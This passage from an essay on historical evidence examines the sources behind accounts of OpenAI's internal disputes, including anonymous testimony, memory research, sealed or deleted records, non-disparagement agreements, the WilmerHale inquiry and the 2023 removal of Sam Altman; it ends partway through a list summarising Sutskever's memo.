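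Masley could find the mistake because the claim rested on public numbers, but he could not have caught an error in a remark that an unnamed executive remembers from a meeting in 2019. Almost nobody outside the meeting can challenge such a remark, and the people who were there may have reasons to keep quiet. So the lack of published corrections to the private scenes in these books is weak evidence that the scenes are accurate.

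People ask for anonymity because they fear for their jobs, shares or friendships, and sometimes because they want to attack a rival without being identified. Farrow said that sources were very wary of being quoted when he began, and that several were speaking openly by the end. Meanwhile, Altman's standing in Silicon Valley had fallen. Someone who defended him in 2023 and criticised him in 2026 may have learned more in between, or may have noticed that criticising him had become less risky.

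Readers also learn more from some descriptions of anonymous sources than from others. For their article in To Vima, Hagey and Berber Jin interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as "people close to the leaders". An employee may have been present at a quarrel, while a person close to a leader may be a friend or spouse who heard about it later.

### Second-hand evidence

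*Second-hand evidence* is a statement about events that the speaker learned of from someone else. Fortune (2025) repeats an account from Hao's book of how Dario and Daniela Amodei criticised Altman after they left OpenAI. The Amodeis spoke to people around them, who then spoke to Hao. At least two other people therefore chose how to word the criticism before it reached Fortune's readers, and any of them could have made it harsher.

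Courts generally exclude second-hand statements offered to prove that what they assert is true, because the other side cannot cross-examine the original speaker. Historians can't be that strict. They use such statements but try to trace each one to someone who saw or heard the event, and they count those witnesses instead of the people who repeat the story.

Suppose a witness is three times as likely to tell a story if it is true as if it is false. One such account should triple the odds that the story is true. Accounts from two witnesses who observed the event separately multiply the odds by nine, and accounts from ten multiply them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But if nine of the ten heard the story from the first, the odds have still only tripled. Those nine accounts are good evidence that the first person told the story, and perhaps of when, but they are not further evidence that the event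 happened.

Farrow and Marantz spent months investigating a damaging rumour about Altman's private life and found no corroboration. Government officials, investors and rivals had called Farrow about it, and people at industry conferences repeated it as common knowledge, so a less patient writer could have reported that a dozen well-placed sources had confirmed it. Farrow told WNYC Studios that Altman's opponents were pushing the rumour, and that the reporters had dossiers from intermediaries, some of whom Musk had paid. Musk declined an interview.

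Readers often have trouble telling whether two reports share a source. In 2025 Hao wrote in *The Atlantic* that Ilya Sutskever had said that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button". Farrow and Marantz quoted almost the same words a year later. They may have found a second witness or a document, or they may have spoken to Hao's source. Even people inside OpenAI had this difficulty, since Sutskever acknowledged in his deposition that much of his case against Altman had come from Mira Murati.

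Witnesses who were all present can also lose their independence by talking to each other. In an experiment by Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan (2003), the two members of each pair watched an incident filmed from different angles, with different details visible, but believed they had seen the same film. After the pairs discussed it, 71% of the participants reported at least one detail that they could only have got from their partner. The founders and former employees of OpenAI have been discussing their quarrels for years, so their accounts may not be independent either.

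False second-hand evidence can still matter to a historian, because people act on it. According to Hao's book, as summarised by 中国企业家杂志, OpenAI's safety staff stopped resisting the release of GPT-3 in 2020 after hearing that Google was about to launch a similar model, which Google did not do then. In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI's leaders heard that Anthropic might soon release a chatbot and rushed ChatGPT out in about two weeks, though Hao writes that Anthropic had no such plan. A source who repeats either rumour today may be an excellent witness to why OpenAI acted when it did, despite being a poor witness to what Google or Anthropic intended.

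### What memory keeps

Even a first-hand witness has only memory to rely on unless he wrote something down. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had a rare chance to check one such memory against a recording. In June 1973 John Dean, Richard Nixon's former White House counsel, told a Senate committee about his conversations with the president on the cover-up of the Watergate burglary. His 245-page opening statement was so detailed that reporters called him a human tape recorder. It later emerged that Nixon had been taping the meetings.

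In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), Neisser compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two meetings. Dean remembered the first, from September 15, 1972, poorly. He attributed opening remarks to Nixon that the president had not made, and he remembered warning that the affair might unravel some day. On the tape he told Nixon almost the opposite: "Nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise." He remembered the meeting of March 21, 1973, much more accurately, especially the report he had prepared beforehand and delivered himself.

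Dean was wrong about the words and sometimes about the gist of a whole conversation, but he was right that Nixon knew of the cover-up and approved of it, which mattered most. Neisser thought Dean had blended themes from many meetings into single scenes. He also noticed that the errors tended to make Dean's role larger and more creditable.

Neisser's finding about Dean does not show that witnesses at OpenAI who get the scenes wrong must have the pattern right. Neisser could tell that Dean had the pattern right only because he had the tapes. A witness with a mistaken general view of someone would fill in scenes the same way, and they would seem just as convincing. Dean was also a single witness with an unusually strong personal stake, and he had prepared with newspaper cuttings.

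Neisser and Nicole Harsch tested a larger group after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded on January 28, 1986. The next morning, 106 students at Emory University wrote down how they had heard the news. About two and a half years later, 44 of them answered the same questions again. Neisser and Harsch (1992) scored the new answers against the old on a scale from 0 to 7, based on details such as where the students had been and who had told them. The average score was 2.95, with eleven students scoring zero and only three getting everything right. Yet the 44 students' average confidence in their answers was above 4 on a five-point scale.

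When the researchers later showed students what they had written in 1986, those who had been wrong did not recover the original memory. Some students had evidently replaced it with a more typical one. Nine had first written that they learned of the disaster from television, but 19 later remembered it that way. The lesson for historians is about detail, because the students knew that the shuttle had exploded but were wrong, and often certain, about their own circumstances when they found out.

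Later studies qualify both findings. The day after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Jennifer Talarico and David Rubin (2003) asked 54 students how they had heard the news and what they remembered of an ordinary event from the same days. Over the following months, both memories became inconsistent at about the same rate, but the students remained highly confident in their memories of hearing about the attacks. William Hirst and colleagues (2009) surveyed more than 3,000 Americans over three years and found that most of the forgetting happened in the first year. After that, people's accounts changed little, and their mistakes persisted. People remembered their own emotions less accurately than where they had been. This is a problem for historians of AI companies, who often want to know how frightened or angry someone was.

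People seem to remember an event better when they took part in it. Neisser and colleagues (1996) found that Californians who had lived through the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake remembered their experiences almost perfectly a year and a half later, while people in Atlanta who had only heard the news did much worse. Nicholas Diamond and colleagues (2020) asked people to recall a guided tour they had taken and found that more than 90% of the details they gave were correct, although they left out a great deal. Participants in a quarrel at OpenAI are more like the Californians than the people in Atlanta. But the earthquake survivors didn't have to remember exactly who said what, and they had no lawsuit or rival company to think about.

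### The quarrel over selling AGI

Two careful accounts of an early dispute at OpenAI agree on the outline but differ considerably in the details. In Hagey and Jin's version in To Vima, an adviser whom Dario Amodei had hired gave a presentation in the fall of 2017 on how OpenAI might help companies and governments coordinate. Greg Brockman took from it the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

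Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, discuss what they call OpenAI's "country plan". Farrow described it to WNYC Studios as a plot, entertained at the highest levels of the company, to sell the technology to the highest international bidder and set China, Russia and the United States against one another. He also reported OpenAI's reply that it was one of many ideas and came to nothing. Marantz added that one defence was that they had discussed giving the technology away, not selling it.

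A historian can safely write that OpenAI's leaders discussed supplying advanced AI to rival powers, that this alarmed some of the staff, and that the company did not do it. The purpose of the proposal is much less certain. Brockman may have wanted either to keep the powers in balance or to play them off against each other, or people may have understood the same loose proposal differently. Only notes or slides from 2017 could do much to settle the question.

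### Altman and the Amodeis in the conference room

The best-known accounts describe a confrontation in early 2020, before the Amodeis left. Hagey and Jin write that Altman called Dario and Daniela into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it, and he told them that another senior executive had said so. Daniela fetched the executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having named her as his source, and the Amodeis began to shout at him.

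Farrow tells nearly the same story, but his version of the accusation is vaguer, that the two Amodeis were overly political and working against Altman, and he doesn't mention shouting. He attributes the story to "someone there". By the end of the scene four people were in the room: Altman, the two Amodeis and the executive. Any first-hand source must be one of the four, and the Amodeis now run a company that competes with Altman's. The two articles may well rest on the same person's memory, in which case their agreement adds little evidence that the story is accurate.

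eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* repeats the *Journal*'s story and so adds no witness. It does add a mistake, dating Dario's departure to 2021 instead of the end of 2020. It also states flatly that OpenAI rejected his conditions for staying, which Hagey and Jin only imply.

Amodei took notes during his time at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) lists him among the employees whose memos Farrow and Marantz drew on. A note he made that day would be better evidence of the date and wording than anything he or Altman could remember in 2026, but it would still be one angry participant's record of what he thought he had heard. An account from someone a participant briefed afterwards is weaker still, because it can confirm only that the participant was already telling the story. Altman's recollection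 deserves the same treatment as Amodei's, since he was also there and has as much reason to remember what happened favourably.

It seems fairly well established that Altman accused the Amodeis of disloyalty and that the executive did not support him. The damaging claim, that he then denied what he had said minutes earlier, depends on his exact words. He might have lied, or he might have said something like "I hear from her team that people are complaining", which the Amodeis took as naming the executive. Dean's testimony is a reason for caution, because he reversed his own side of a conversation when recalling it nine months later, and these witnesses were recalling events from about six years earlier.

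Hao's book contains a similar scene from 2023. According to the summary by 中国企业家杂志, Altman told Sutskever that another director agreed Helen Toner should leave the board, but the director denied this when Sutskever checked. Two independent incidents would make a habit more likely. But anyone who describes the 2020 quarrel today probably also knows about 2023, and may unconsciously tell the first story to match the second. Farrow introduced the quarrel as an example of Altman's habit of telling people what they want to hear, and a writer looking for an example naturally picks the one that fits best.

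The same difficulty arises in a much less important story. Colleagues told Farrow that Altman had claimed to be a champion table-tennis player and then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman replied that he had probably been joking. If so, the colleagues may have remembered his words correctly but not his tone.

### Shivon Zilis on the stand

Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and the mother of four of Musk's children, testified in *Musk v. Altman* on May 6, 2026. Local News Matters (2026) reported that she answered questions about her time on the board and a six-week period when the founders considered new structures for raising money. She was describing events more than eight years old, with her own messages in front of her.

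Around the time Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI. TechYes describes this as an offer to keep funnelling him information. Under questioning by Musk's side at the trial, she explained that Musk and OpenAI had been "going through this weird half-breakup". OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then brought out that Zilis had not remembered this context at her deposition, when she was questioned under oath before the trial. "Your long-lost memories have been recovered," Eddy said. Musk's lawyers objected, and the judge upheld the objection. According to TechYes, this was one of several memories Zilis seemed to have regained since the deposition.

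This doesn't prove that Zilis made anything up. Rereading old messages can bring back things a person couldn't recall unprompted, and lawyers routinely tell witnesses not to guess at a deposition, so "I don't remember" may only mean "I'm not sure". But she may also have worked out from the messages what she must have meant, and come to experience that inference as a memory. The Emory students' failure to recover anything when they saw their own handwriting is a reason for caution, although what they were trying to recall mattered much less to them. An observer couldn't tell a recovered memory from a plausible reconstruction, and perhaps Zilis couldn't either.

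The text is solid evidence that she asked Musk the question. Her explanation needs support from something she could not have learned while preparing for the trial. Her phrase about a half-breakup fits the known dates, but anyone who had read the case file could have come up with it. A message from 2018 in which she described the situation that way to someone else would be far more persuasive.

Brockman's explanations of his journal have the same weakness, since he too was interpreting old private words for a jury after preparing with lawyers.

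## Records that were deleted, sealed or never written

Historians need other evidence to test a diary entry or a memory. At OpenAI, some participants in the disputes used disappearing messages, and others signed promises never to criticise the company. Investigators in the one formal inquiry into Sam Altman's dismissal gave directors their findings orally.

### Where silence enters the record

In *Silencing the past*, first published in 1995, the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (2015) asked why Western historians had written so little about the Haitian Revolution. He argued that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when writers retrieve facts for a narrative, and when people later decide what was significant. Overland's *Silencing the past* (2020), an essay on his work, quotes his view that silences are "active", meaning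 that they result from what people do. They need not be deliberate, since anyone who writes down one remark at a meeting leaves out others.

Ronan Farrow told The Verge that one OpenAI director apparently wanted to vote against turning the company into a for-profit. Farrow said a lawyer at the meeting warned that a vote against could attract too much scrutiny, and the vote was recorded as an abstention. OpenAI disputes this account. If Farrow is right, historians who rely on the minutes will have an authentic record from the time that misstates the director's position.

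A document can exist and still be missing from archives. Ilya Sutskever wrote a memo about Altman for the outside directors and a similar one about Greg Brockman. At Sutskever's deposition in October 2025, Elon Musk's lawyer asked who had a copy of the Brockman memo. Sutskever answered "various lawyers", and his own lawyer told him not to say more.

At the same deposition, Sutskever said he had come to see the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge" after relying on what Mira Murati told him. Mint's summary of *The New Yorker*'s investigation and CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* both repeat his accusation that Altman lied but omit this qualification, which is a silence of retrieval. Reporters have to leave things out of short articles, but many readers will have assumed that Sutskever saw everything he described.

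Writers have argued about whether Microsoft bypassed a safety board when its chatbot was tested in India in 2022. They have shown much less interest in the Indians who used the chatbot, and readers have heard almost nothing from those users except one complaint on a support forum.

Trouillot distinguished these moments because "not all silences are equal" and historians cannot repair them all in the same way. He told the story of a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution by rearranging evidence that was already available. A writer can likewise restore Sutskever's qualification by reading the deposition. But if nobody wrote down how the director meant to vote, a writer can correct the minutes only from the memories of those present.

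### Sutskever's disappearing message

Sutskever sent his 52-page memo on Altman to Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley in a disappearing email because, he testified, he was worried about leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

A copy of the memo survived, and Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed it to Sutskever as Exhibit 19. Mint, following *The New Yorker*, describes about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents. Both page counts may be right, since the larger one may include the memo on Brockman.

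The text of the memo therefore survived, but historians may have lost the evidence of how its readers received it. An ordinary email would show when it reached each director, whether anyone forwarded it and what they replied. The record of the memo's origin is also incomplete. Sutskever testified that the outside directors had asked him to prepare it, but he could not remember exactly what they said, or whether the request came from D'Angelo alone or from all three. By his account, they had already been discussing Altman's conduct and wanted screenshots to support the discussion. Historians should read the memo as a case assembled for people who already had doubts, not as an unprompted warning or a balanced review.

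The first excerpts of Sutskever's deposition to circulate skip from page 132 to 166 and from 169 to 300. Just before the second gap, Molo asks why the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman, and no answer appears. Sutskever's lawyer had also designated the testimony highly confidential, and she stopped him from saying what he thought his OpenAI shares were worth when the board fired Altman in 2023. CNA reported that seven months after the deposition, he told the court his stake was worth about $7 billion. Trials can make public what lawyers have kept confidential, but this figure is for 2026 and doesn't show what he thought the shares were worth in 2023.

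### What departing employees signed

Former employees could have filled some of these gaps, but OpenAI gave them a strong reason to keep quiet. On May 17, 2024, the news site Vox revealed the agreement that the company had been asking departing employees to sign. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2024), the agreement forbade them "for the rest of their lives, from criticizing their former employer", and even from acknowledging that it existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all the equity they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

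Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its papers. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On May 22 Vox published documents that made both statements harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity. On April 10, 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity, and all three signatures on the page were his. Those papers allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity or stop people from selling it.

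Altman's signature shows that he approved the papers and could have known what was in them, but not that he read the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. His denial was also ambiguous. He may have meant that he didn't know the clauses existed, or that he didn't know his staff were using them to pressure people. His signature is relevant mainly to the first. The evidence against Kwon is somewhat stronger, because the letter he signed stated the condition in plain language. A covering email from the lawyers who prepared the 2023 papers might settle what Altman knew. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

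Altman's other claim, that OpenAI had never taken back any equity, may be true but less reassuring than it sounds. The company gave at least two people only seven days to sign. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him that he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional opportunities for employees of a private company to sell their equity. He would have kept his equity but might never have been able to sell it. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else.

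Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported on May 23 that OpenAI was releasing most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. The exception was for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. In a memo seen by CNBC, OpenAI assured former employees that their equity was safe whether or not they had signed the agreement. The company also removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

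If someone left OpenAI between 2019 and May 2024 and said nothing critical in public, a historian can't infer that the person was content, because a non-disparagement agreement may have kept them quiet. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, some former staff tried to make such silences easier to interpret by stating whether the agreement bound them. One had left before earning any equity. Another had signed, but thought it absurd that OpenAI could sue over a true and reasonable remark, and so assumed the company didn't mean the agreement to be read that strictly. So a person could sign without feeling silenced. It is harder to interpret the silence of those who didn't reply to the post, because they may be bound by the agreement or may never have seen the post.

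Anthropic had also used such clauses in some of its severance agreements. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that people who had signed were free to disclose it and to raise concerns about safety.

Employees can also lose their jobs without having signed anything of the kind. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, cites OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that October as evidence that letting the companies oversee themselves is dangerous.

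### The WilmerHale inquiry

The directors who dismissed Altman made an independent inquiry a condition of leaving the board. On December 8, 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Fortune (2024) pointed out on the day the summary was published that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust.

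Farrow told The Verge that he and Andrew Marantz had confirmed that WilmerHale's findings were kept out of writing and given only in oral briefings. He contrasted this with the firm's inquiries into the Enron and WorldCom frauds, which led to hundreds of published pages. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Enron and WorldCom were listed companies whose collapse cost the public a great deal of money. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, a lawyer who advises boards said that boards like to use law firms because attorney-client privilege keeps the findings confidential, and that publishing them is generally not in a company's interest.

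OpenAI's choice not to publish a report isn't surprising. The decision not to write one is odder, and many of the legal experts Farrow consulted found it extraordinary. One possible reason is that a written report can be used in court. Musk first sued OpenAI eight days before the summary appeared, although the directors may have chosen oral briefings well before that.

The participants also disagree about who heard the findings. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides the two directors who oversaw the inquiry had been briefed. Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had been. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow that this was a lie, but Farrow acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed.

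The wording of OpenAI's summary fits the anonymous source's account slightly better. It describes the special committee as acting "with knowledge of the review's findings", but the full board as following the committee's recommendation and relying on "the record developed by WilmerHale". This is weak evidence, because the other directors could have had a briefing that the summary left out, or been briefed later.

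Without a report, outsiders also can't check later descriptions of the findings. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who led the special committee, replied in *The Economist* to criticism from Toner and McCauley. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" had made replacing Altman necessary. The summary was narrower, covering the old board's reasons and whether Altman's conduct had required his removal. They may have fairly paraphrased what WilmerHale told them or overstated it.

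### When silence is evidence

To make an *argument from silence* is to conclude, when no record of an event has been found, that it did not happen. The inference is sound only if the event would have produced a record, the record would have survived, and researchers would have found it.

Suppose each of these steps had a 90% chance of success. If the event happened, researchers would have a record of it about 73% of the time (0.9³), so finding none should cut the odds that it happened to about a quarter of what they were. If each step had only a 50% chance, they would have a record one time in eight, and finding none should reduce the odds by only an eighth. Because the chances multiply, one unlikely step makes a missing record weak evidence, even if the other two steps are very likely to succeed.

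The absence of any public sign of a full report from the WilmerHale inquiry is fairly good evidence that the firm never wrote one, rather than that OpenAI hid it. Both the firm and OpenAI would have kept such a report, and outsiders have had good chances to hear of it, since Farrow and Marantz looked into the inquiry closely and Musk's lawyers had the power to demand documents. OpenAI could have withheld the text as privileged, but the report's existence would have been hard to keep secret from everyone. WilmerHale may still have left other written records, because lawyers who interview dozens of people almost certainly take notes.

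Altman's defenders can't use the lack of a written report to show that the inquiry found nothing damaging, either. If the firm delivered all its findings orally, there would be no written report whether they were damaging or harmless. His critics might reply that a company with a report clearing its chief executive would have published it. That argument has some merit, but a full report could also have exposed employees who spoke in confidence and given Musk's lawyers material for their case. A person close to the inquiry told *The New Yorker*, in a remark Mint quotes, that it "did not conclude that Sam was a George Washington cherry tree of integrity". This anonymous joke is weak evidence of what the inquiry found, though stronger than the absence of a report.

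Outsiders can't check the claim that later directors never had a briefing. Board minutes would normally mention a briefing, and companies keep their minutes, but outsiders haven't seen these. Farrow suggested that if OpenAI sold shares to the public, shareholders could demand the underlying documents under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law, which lets them inspect a company's records for a proper purpose. This might not work, because the board that commissioned the inquiry was the board of the nonprofit, which has no shareholders, and people who bought shares in the business might have no right to the nonprofit's minutes from 2024.

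### Models that nobody can test again

Trouillot counted diaries, buildings and dead bodies among the traces that limit what later writers can plausibly claim. A trained AI model is an unusual trace because researchers can run it again, as Anthropic did when it replayed its security incidents with Claude Mythos 5.

Outsiders can usually test a model only while it is on sale, because most frontier AI companies let people use it over the internet but keep its *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, on their own servers. In an essay on LessWrong, Vale warns that the modern history of AI is being lost as companies retire their models. Vale could find only one other notable discussion of the problem, a 2024 paper by T. Johnson and N. Obradovich.

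Historians can retest the models behind only some contested decisions. OpenAI eventually released the full GPT-2, so anyone can still measure how convincing its fake text was and use the results to judge the company's earlier caution. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for the version of Claude that it trained in 2022 and held back, so claims about how capable or dangerous that model was rest on the company's word and whatever test results it kept. A historian who wanted to know how badly the chatbot in the Indian test could behave would need the exact model behind it and the hidden instructions and filters that Microsoft had placed around it.

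Anthropic made the clearest commitment to preserve old models in November 2025. It promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The 2022 Claude may fall outside this promise because the public never had access to it. Anthropic also did not promise to let outsiders test the models it keeps, or say what would happen to the weights if the company closed.

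Even with a perfectly preserved model, historians would still need the original test records to learn what the company knew when it made its decision. New tests could show what the model was able to do, but later testers have better methods and may discover abilities that nobody could have found at the time.

### What the law makes companies keep

Lawmakers have begun to require some of these records, though for regulators and the public rather than historians. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must publish any important change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. If they redact part of a document, they generally have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and they must keep the full text for five years.

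The same law requires developers to report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and to send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them. Historians will be able to see how a company's published rules changed, but not the incident reports that might explain why.

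The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, went further. It would have required companies to keep their test results, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, for as long as a model was in use and five years after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced much of its text with language modelled on California's. The act takes effect in January 2027 and will require companies to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

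The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets the longest retention period. Companies that sign it agree to keep technical documentation, including descriptions of their safety evaluations, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all signed. The code is voluntary, but it is meant to help companies show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

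The EU's AI Office can ask for this documentation, but it has to protect trade secrets. EU institutions generally open their archives after 30 years and can keep commercially sensitive papers closed for longer. Anything the office never requests will stay with the company, which may destroy it once the ten years are over.

These rules cover models, tests and incidents, but they don't require a company to preserve its directors' messages, put a law firm's findings in writing or store the weights of a retired model. An American company must preserve relevant documents once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and for disputes among executives that duty may matter more to historians than any AI law. But it depends on somebody having grounds to sue, and it often begins after messages have been automatically deleted. A required retention period may also be too short. The public first read Brockman's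 journal more than eight years after he wrote the disputed entries. After that long, a company following California's five-year rule could have destroyed the full text of a redacted safety document.

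## Sam Altman's removal in 2023 and the successive accounts of it

OpenAI's board explained its dismissal of Sam Altman in one sentence on November 17, 2023. Over the next two and a half years, directors, executives and reporters kept adding to that explanation. At different times, readers could conclude that a frightening discovery had prompted the dismissal, that outsiders had staged a coup, or that OpenAI's leaders had fallen out over management.

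### Five days in November

At the start of 2023, Ilya Sutskever could not have won a vote against Altman. Then three directors left the board: the investor Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. Six remained, so Sutskever and the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, together had a majority.

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race on Friday, November 17, when Sutskever invited him to a video call and read out a short statement dismissing him. Microsoft learned of the plan only moments before. The directors made Mira Murati interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned from the company within hours.

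The directors followed legal advice and said very little in public. Altman's advisers used the time to build a case for his return. One of them, the communications strategist Chris Lehane, blamed a coup by effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people who fear advanced AI. Local News Matters reported that McCauley later testified that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup".

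Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to close a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many of them sell shares. Within hours, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would proceed only if Altman returned. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. By Monday most of the staff, including Murati and Sutskever, had signed the letter threatening to leave. Altman returned that week under a board of D'Angelo and two new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

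The letter shows how little support the directors had inside the company. It is poor evidence of whether Altman had been honest with them, because few signers could have known the details of the case against him. They were weighing a one-sentence accusation against the possible collapse of their employer, and colleagues called some who hesitated and pleaded with them to sign.

### The first explanations

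The board's complaint about Altman's candour left people to guess what he had concealed. Hoffman told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of *The New Yorker* that he had looked for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found nothing. On November 18, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent staff a memo that soon leaked. He blamed a breakdown in communication and wrote that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Two days later, Shear also denied that the directors had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

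These denials ruled out the most lurid guesses, but they deserve less weight as evidence that safety was not involved. Neither man had taken part in the vote, both were trying to hold a frightened staff together, and Lightcap soon pressed for a new board. A director who thought Altman had misled the board about a safety review might also have described this to Lightcap as a communication problem.

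On November 22 Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. It linked their letter to a project called Q*, in which a model had reportedly solved mathematical problems at grade-school level. Language models of the time were unreliable at arithmetic, so some researchers saw this as a step towards general reasoning. Reuters had not seen the letter. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received one and that research progress had played no part in the decision.

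Later evidence has not supported the dramatic story that Q* led to Altman's dismissal, though Q* may well have been a real project. Lawyers have since questioned Sutskever, Toner and McCauley under oath about why they acted, and Q* appears in neither the published pages of Sutskever's deposition nor the main reports of Toner's and McCauley's testimony. Anyone who had voted to dismiss Altman because of a dangerous discovery would have had a strong reason to bring it up, because it would have made the vote much easier to defend. Lawyers have released only part of the testimony, so the absence of Q* isn't conclusive, but it counts heavily against the story.

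In December 2023, *The Washington Post* reported that complaints about Altman's allegedly abusive treatment of staff had been a major factor in his removal. Most later accounts focused on his conduct rather than a technical breakthrough. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the WilmerHale inquiry also ruled out product safety as the old board's motive.

### Toner's explanation and the books of 2025

In May 2024 Toner explained the dismissal on a podcast, the first detailed account from a director who had voted for it. She said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT or about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" to the board and supplied screenshots as evidence.

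Toner contradicted Lightcap's memo on one point by counting statements about safety processes among the board's reasons. Her explanation also made a single hidden cause less likely. She had lost her seat in the affair and wanted to defend her decision, so her account needed support from others. The ChatGPT part of it got some support in 2026, when Zilis testified that "the entire board" had complained about the lack of communication, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which reposted a Business Insider report.

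Toner's story changed slightly. In 2024 she said on a podcast that the directors had learned of ChatGPT on Twitter. In her deposition she said she first heard of it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. The news did not come from Altman in either version. The two versions may describe how different directors found out, or she may have shortened the story for the podcast.

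The books published in 2025 shifted attention from the outside directors to two insiders, Sutskever and Murati. This weakened the idea of a coup by effective altruists, since neither belonged to the group that Altman's allies had blamed. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* gave Sutskever a motive connected with safety. Fortune (2025) summarised her portrait of him as a "safety-minded" scientist whose plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were derailed when ChatGPT set off a rush for funding. In a passage that Slashdot quoted, Hao attributed the failure of the dismissal to "a lack of clarity from the board about their reasons" and to Sutskever's loss of resolve once OpenAI seemed likely to fall apart.

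Keach Hagey published her account of the removal in *The Wall Street Journal* on March 28, 2025. She wrote that Sutskever had been waiting for "board dynamics" that would allow Altman's replacement, and that he was astounded by the staff's reaction because he "had expected the employees of OpenAI to cheer". Sutskever had not spoken to her and did not know who had. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him about both passages that October, he confirmed the first and corrected the second, saying he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

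Readers can seldom check so directly what a writer says a person was thinking. Hagey's sources were right about Sutskever's plans, which he could have discussed with them, but they exaggerated his expectations. The exaggeration matters because expecting cheers would make him look much more naive than expecting indifference.

### Sutskever under oath

Sutskever gave his deposition on October 1, 2025. The excerpts posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contain his first detailed description of his memo. He said he had considered removing Altman for "at least a year", though he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible. When a lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." This testimony contradicted the idea that he acted out of sudden alarm in November 2023.

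The 52-page memo began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever then arranged his examples under headings:

- **Lying about a safety review.** Altman had allegedly misrepresented to Murati what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about sending GPT-4 Turbo to the Deployment Safety Board.
- **Pitting people against each other.** The examples included Daniela Amodei against Murati, and Dario Amodei against Brockman and Sutskever.
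- **Conflicting promises.** Altman had told Sutskever and another research leader, Jakub Pachocki, different things about how the company would be run.
- **Retaliation.** Altman had allegedly retaliated in subtle ways after Murati gave him critical feedback.
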